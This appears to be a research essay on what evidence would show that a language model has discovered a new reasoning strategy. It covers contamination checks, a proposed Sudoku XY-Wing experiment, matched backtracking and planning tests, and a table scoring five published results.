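| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the n-letter words one can make from n − 1 each of A, B and C |

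A solver can do the training problem in the last row by listing cases according to the number of Cs. For the test problem, the list of cases grows with $n$, so it is much easier to count all $3^n$ sequences and subtract the three that repeat one letter $n$ times. This gives $3^n - 3$, or 240 for five-letter words.

RL improved the model on harder problems of a familiar kind. It helped little when the model had to combine two skills, and accuracy on most of the transformative problem families stayed near zero. In the later DELTA study, which has the same first author, results for combined skills in programming were much better. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often join two pieces of code without inventing a new way to reason, whereas solving a mathematical problem may take more than applying two methods side by side.

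These levels describe how the test problems relate to the training problems, but don't account for what else the model has read. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique in combinatorics, and GPT-5.4 used it for the towers of coloured cubes. A model trained on web text could therefore pass the transformative test by remembering a method, and a small network could make a real discovery at the compositional level. A study should report how far a strategy departs from the training problems and whether the model could have read it elsewhere.

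### Seven requirements

To show that a model has acquired a new strategy, a study would need:

1. A definition that lets other people recognize the strategy in the model's work. Without one, researchers can call any improvement a new strategy after the fact.
2. A record showing that the strategy was absent from the training data, the prompts and any documents the model could open. It isn't enough for the problems to be new, because an old method may solve them.
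3. Test problems that known strategies can't solve within the allowed time, text or number of attempts. Otherwise, a correct answer doesn't show which strategy the model used.
4. Evidence that the strategy produced the answer. A model that makes many guesses can succeed without any strategy if a program picks out the right one.
5. Successful reuse on new problems. A step that worked once may have been lucky.
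6. An upper limit on how often the base model already used the strategy. Training may only have made an occasional habit more common.
7. A repetition outside the toy task. The result may otherwise depend on some peculiarity of the puzzle or its format.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet for large models. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. They wrote 60 problems by hand and generated another 120 from random machines. They searched for matches to the handwritten problems in the top 100 Google results, standard textbooks, GitHub and course websites. They acknowledge that they still can't guarantee the problems were absent from the models' training data.

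The models solved 84% to 90% of a set of published problems, but only 21% to 59% of the new ones when asked directly. Shelat and colleagues attribute the gap to memorization. Some of it may reflect difficulty, since 41% of the new problems were in the hardest category. For the generated problems, that category meant deeply nested expressions and machines with at least 13 states. Even a perfect search would have shown only that the problems were new, not that they required new strategies, because textbook procedures can solve them. The researchers used one such procedure to produce the answers to the generated problems.

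In the DELTA paper, Sun and colleagues make a similar case for their robot factories, and add that solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites. The lack of text solutions is good evidence that the model hadn't seen the solutions, but not that the general method was new to it.

The sixth requirement is to count uses of the strategy as well as correct answers, because a base model may already use the strategy without ever solving the problem. Suppose a base model uses a certain shortcut in 2% of its attempts, but completes the rest of the solution in only 1% of those. It would then produce a full solution once in 5,000 attempts on average. In 1,024 attempts, it would use the shortcut about 20 times but have an 81% chance of never solving the problem.

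### A Sudoku experiment with one strategy left out

Shah and colleagues suggested that future work examine how far next-token prediction can yield new strategies. Their materials would be a good starting point. The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment.

The researchers run the Sudoku solver on the public collection twice, once with all seven strategies and once without the XY-Wing. Puzzles that the solver can finish without the XY-Wing go into the training set, and those it can finish only with the XY-Wing go into the test set. The researchers then train a network from scratch on the training set, using the order in which the six-strategy solver fills the cells.

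Suppose that the six strategies have run out on a test puzzle, and that these four cells are still empty:

| Cell | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 (the pivot) | 4, 7 |
| Row 1, column 6 | 4, 9 |
| Row 5, column 1 | 7, 9 |
| Row 5, column 6 (the target) | 3, 9 |

If the pivot is 4, the other cell in row 1 must be 9. If the pivot is 7, the other cell in column 1 must be 9. The target shares a column with the first of these cells and a row with the second, so it can't be 9 in either case. It must therefore be 3, a deduction called the XY-Wing.

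Leaving the XY-Wing out of the solver doesn't remove all examples of it from the training data. Some training boards will contain the pattern by chance, and the solver will have found the target digit in another way. The network would then train on examples in which the pattern is followed by the digit that an XY-Wing would give. The researchers would have to find and remove these boards, or at least report how many there were.

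Guessing is a serious alternative explanation for a solved puzzle. A network that has not learned the XY-Wing can still write a 3 in the target cell half the time, and may then finish the puzzle with easy deductions. If it gets several attempts, its score is almost no evidence that it has learned the strategy.

The researchers should therefore stop each puzzle where the six strategies run out and ask the network for the digit in the target cell, as Shah and colleagues did when they read off candidate sets. They also need comparison boards with a broken wing, for example with 7 and 8 in the third cell instead of 7 and 9. On these boards the target should still have two candidates, and the right digit should still be the same, but only a longer argument should be able to prove it. In the ideal case, three kinds of network would give different results:

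| What the network does | Correct with an intact wing | Correct with a broken wing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the XY-Wing | 100% | 50% |
| Looks ahead in general | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 boards of each kind, a guesser would nearly always get between 450 and 550 right, so the differences would be easy to see. The last row matters because a network could also reject the 9 by trying it out. A 9 in the target forces a 4 and a 7 into the two neighbouring cells, which leaves no digit for the pivot. This general look-ahead would also be new relative to the training data, and more useful than the XY-Wing, but it would be a different strategy.

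After next-token training alone, the network would most likely guess, because no training puzzle gives it a reason to learn the XY-Wing. That result would be little evidence of whether it could learn the strategy when it needed to. In a second stage, the researchers could apply RL to some of the puzzles that require the wing and reward only completed grids. Lucky guesses would provide enough early rewards to learn from, but RL might only make the network more confident in its guesses, so the researchers would need to use the broken wings again. To test reuse, they could hold back one arrangement, such as wings in which the pivot shares a box with one of its partners, and see whether the network handles it.

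A model trained on web text would be unsuitable for this experiment. Sudoku websites explain the XY-Wing by name, and Shah and colleagues adapted their solver from a public program on GitHub. If such a model started to use the XY-Wing after RL, it might have learned the strategy from web text. This would be possible even if the model hadn't used the strategy before RL, because models often fail to apply what they have learned.

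Researchers could repeat the design with Zebra puzzles. The generator's solver combines up to three clues at a time, so they could train a network on puzzles that need at most two clues at once and test it on puzzles that need three. Beyond toy tasks, they could use formal proofs, where a program can list the theorems that each proof relies on. They would remove every proof that uses a particular technique and train a model from scratch on the rest, though the remaining proofs might not be enough to train a competent model.

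### Matched tests for backtracking and planning

Countdown and Sudoku differ in their rules, solution length and amount of guessing. To isolate backtracking, a researcher could compare two groups of Sudokus with the same number of empty cells and the same amount of work to undo. In the first group, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction after 24 forced entries. In the second, it leads to another guess after eight entries, and both options for that guess each fail after eight more. The solver writes and discards 24 entries in either case, but in the second group it has to keep track of two open choices.

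If a model fails only because it makes occasional slips, it should do equally well on both groups. A lower score on the second group would suggest trouble with nested choices. The researcher should write the first wrong digit into the model's answer, since a model that guessed correctly would not need to go back. The researcher should also check whether the board after each retreat matches the board before the guess, because a model can write that it is going back and then continue from the wrong position.

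A matched test of planning needs problems of equal length that differ in how long a mistake takes to show. For example, a counter could start at 0 and keep only the last digit of any result. The player first adds 1 or 2, then follows a fixed list of 20 instructions, and loses if the counter ever returns to 0. If the list begins with "double, add 3, double", a player who added 1 sees 2, 5 and 0 and loses at the third instruction, while a player who added 2 sees 4, 7 and 4 and continues. The researcher can write lists in which the wrong choice fails after one, four or sixteen instructions, while the right choice always survives to the end.

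Every problem has the same length and one real decision, so only the planning horizon changes. Looking further ahead also takes more arithmetic, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. The researcher should therefore ask the same model, in separate problems, to work out what the counter shows after a given number of instructions. If it can do this reliably for sixteen instructions but picks the right first move only half the time, it isn't using its arithmetic to look ahead. If both scores fall together, the arithmetic may be the problem. The game is still much simpler than planning a year's work, where each decision leads to further ones, but a researcher could add a second and a third choice later.

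### How to recognize a strategy

All of these designs depend on identifying which strategy a model used. The most dependable way is to have a program check every step against known rules, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did. This only works for steps that the model writes down in a formal language.

Qin and colleagues cite mistake counts as evidence that their backtracking model found new search strategies. These counts are easier to collect but much less informative. The search program that the model learned from would also make a different number of mistakes if it tried the operations in another order, and that would hardly be a new strategy.

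For ordinary mathematics, people or other models have to sort the solutions by their main idea. Yang and colleagues needed both, and some of their labels remained doubtful. Doubtful labels matter little when estimating how varied a model's solutions are, but they are a serious problem for a claim of a new strategy that rests on a handful of solutions that fit no known group.

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) tried to find strategies without labels. They define a strategy as the broad procedure behind a solution, as opposed to its wording or format. Their method splits a model into a router, which selects a hidden code based on the problem, and a generator, which writes the solution with that code as an extra input. Ideally, each region of the code space would correspond to one strategy.

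With standard training methods, the generator learned to ignore the code, since the original model could already write good solutions without it. To address this, Altabaa and Lafferty put more weight on tokens that were hard for the original model to predict. The idea is that a few uncertain points determine the strategy and make much of what follows predictable. In a sorting problem, for example, the first comparison may reveal the algorithm. When they reversed the weighting, the codes matched the strategies less well.

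They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including sorting, addition and finding a path through a grid. To check that a code had a stable meaning, they took the code chosen for one problem, reused it on another, and measured

$$\Pr[\text{strategy}(Y) = \text{strategy}(Y')],$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two solutions. Their method did much better on this measure than the standard ones, and the model went on producing valid solutions. The stability had limits, though. When one model learned all six kinds of problem, the same region of the code could mean one strategy for sorting and an unrelated one for addition.

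This is a promising way to sort solutions, but it would need more work to detect new strategies. The researchers had trained the original model on examples of known strategies, and they needed a program that recognized those strategies to score the result. The method also learns from the original model's solutions, so it would probably miss a strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts. It might be more useful after RL has made a strategy common. Experts could examine a cluster of solutions that matches no known strategy, but they would still have to check whether the strategy was in the model's training data.

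### Five results against the requirements

The table applies the seven requirements to five results: DELTA's robot factories, the shortcuts Abdulsalam and colleagues found in their grammar and in logic circuits, the solutions-only Countdown model of Qin and colleagues, the 50 unmatched competition solutions of Yang and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra's proofs for Erdős problems.

| Requirement | Robot factories | Grammar and circuits | Countdown | Competition solutions | Erdős proofs |
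|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable strategy | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Absent from training and prompts | Language yes, method probably not | Grammar yes, circuits no | Can't tell without a definition | Unknown | Solutions yes, methods unknown |
| Known strategies fail within the budget | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| More than guessing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reuse on new problems | Probably, within one family | Yes | Can't tell without a definition | Not tested | Not yet shown |
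| Limit on earlier use | Complete solutions only | Partly | No earlier model | No | No |
| Repeated outside a toy task | No | No | No | Not a toy task | Not a toy task |

The grammar study comes closest. Its circuit experiments usefully repeat the test in a much larger model, but the circuits are still artificial. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that before RL the larger model never applied a shortcut it had not been shown, which is more informative than a count of solved circuits.

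One of the gaps would be fairly easy to close, because the factories are programs and someone could check whether those that solve the puzzles all keep track of partial matches in the same way. For Countdown, the training data are known but the network's method isn't, while for the competition solutions and the Erdős proofs, the method is known but the training data aren't.

### Would human inventions pass?

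Most human inventions would not meet all of these requirements, so it may seem unfair to apply them to a model. Nobody recorded everything Newton read, for example, or measured how often he had used an idea before he published it.

A strategy that fails one of these requirements may still be new, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. For people, other evidence can help show whether a strategy is new. A person reads only a tiny part of what a large model is trained on, and historians can use letters and notebooks to trace where an idea came from. New combinations of familiar steps can also meet the requirements, and the shortcuts in the grammar come close to meeting them all.

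The objection is stronger against the third requirement, because many valuable strategies are just faster ways to solve problems that people could already solve. Anyone can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, but it is much quicker to notice that they form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, which gives 5,050. This is why the requirement refers to a budget. Adding the numbers in order takes 99 additions, so a limit of ten operations would rule out the slower method, even though it works, and allow the faster one.

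How much of the list matters depends on why someone is asking. A mathematician who needs a proof can use it regardless of where its method came from. Someone who wants to predict whether a model can solve problems that no published method solves needs to know whether the model devised its earlier methods or learned them from its training data. For the largest models, only the developers can currently check the training data, but they could let independent researchers search it for a specific strategy without publishing the data.
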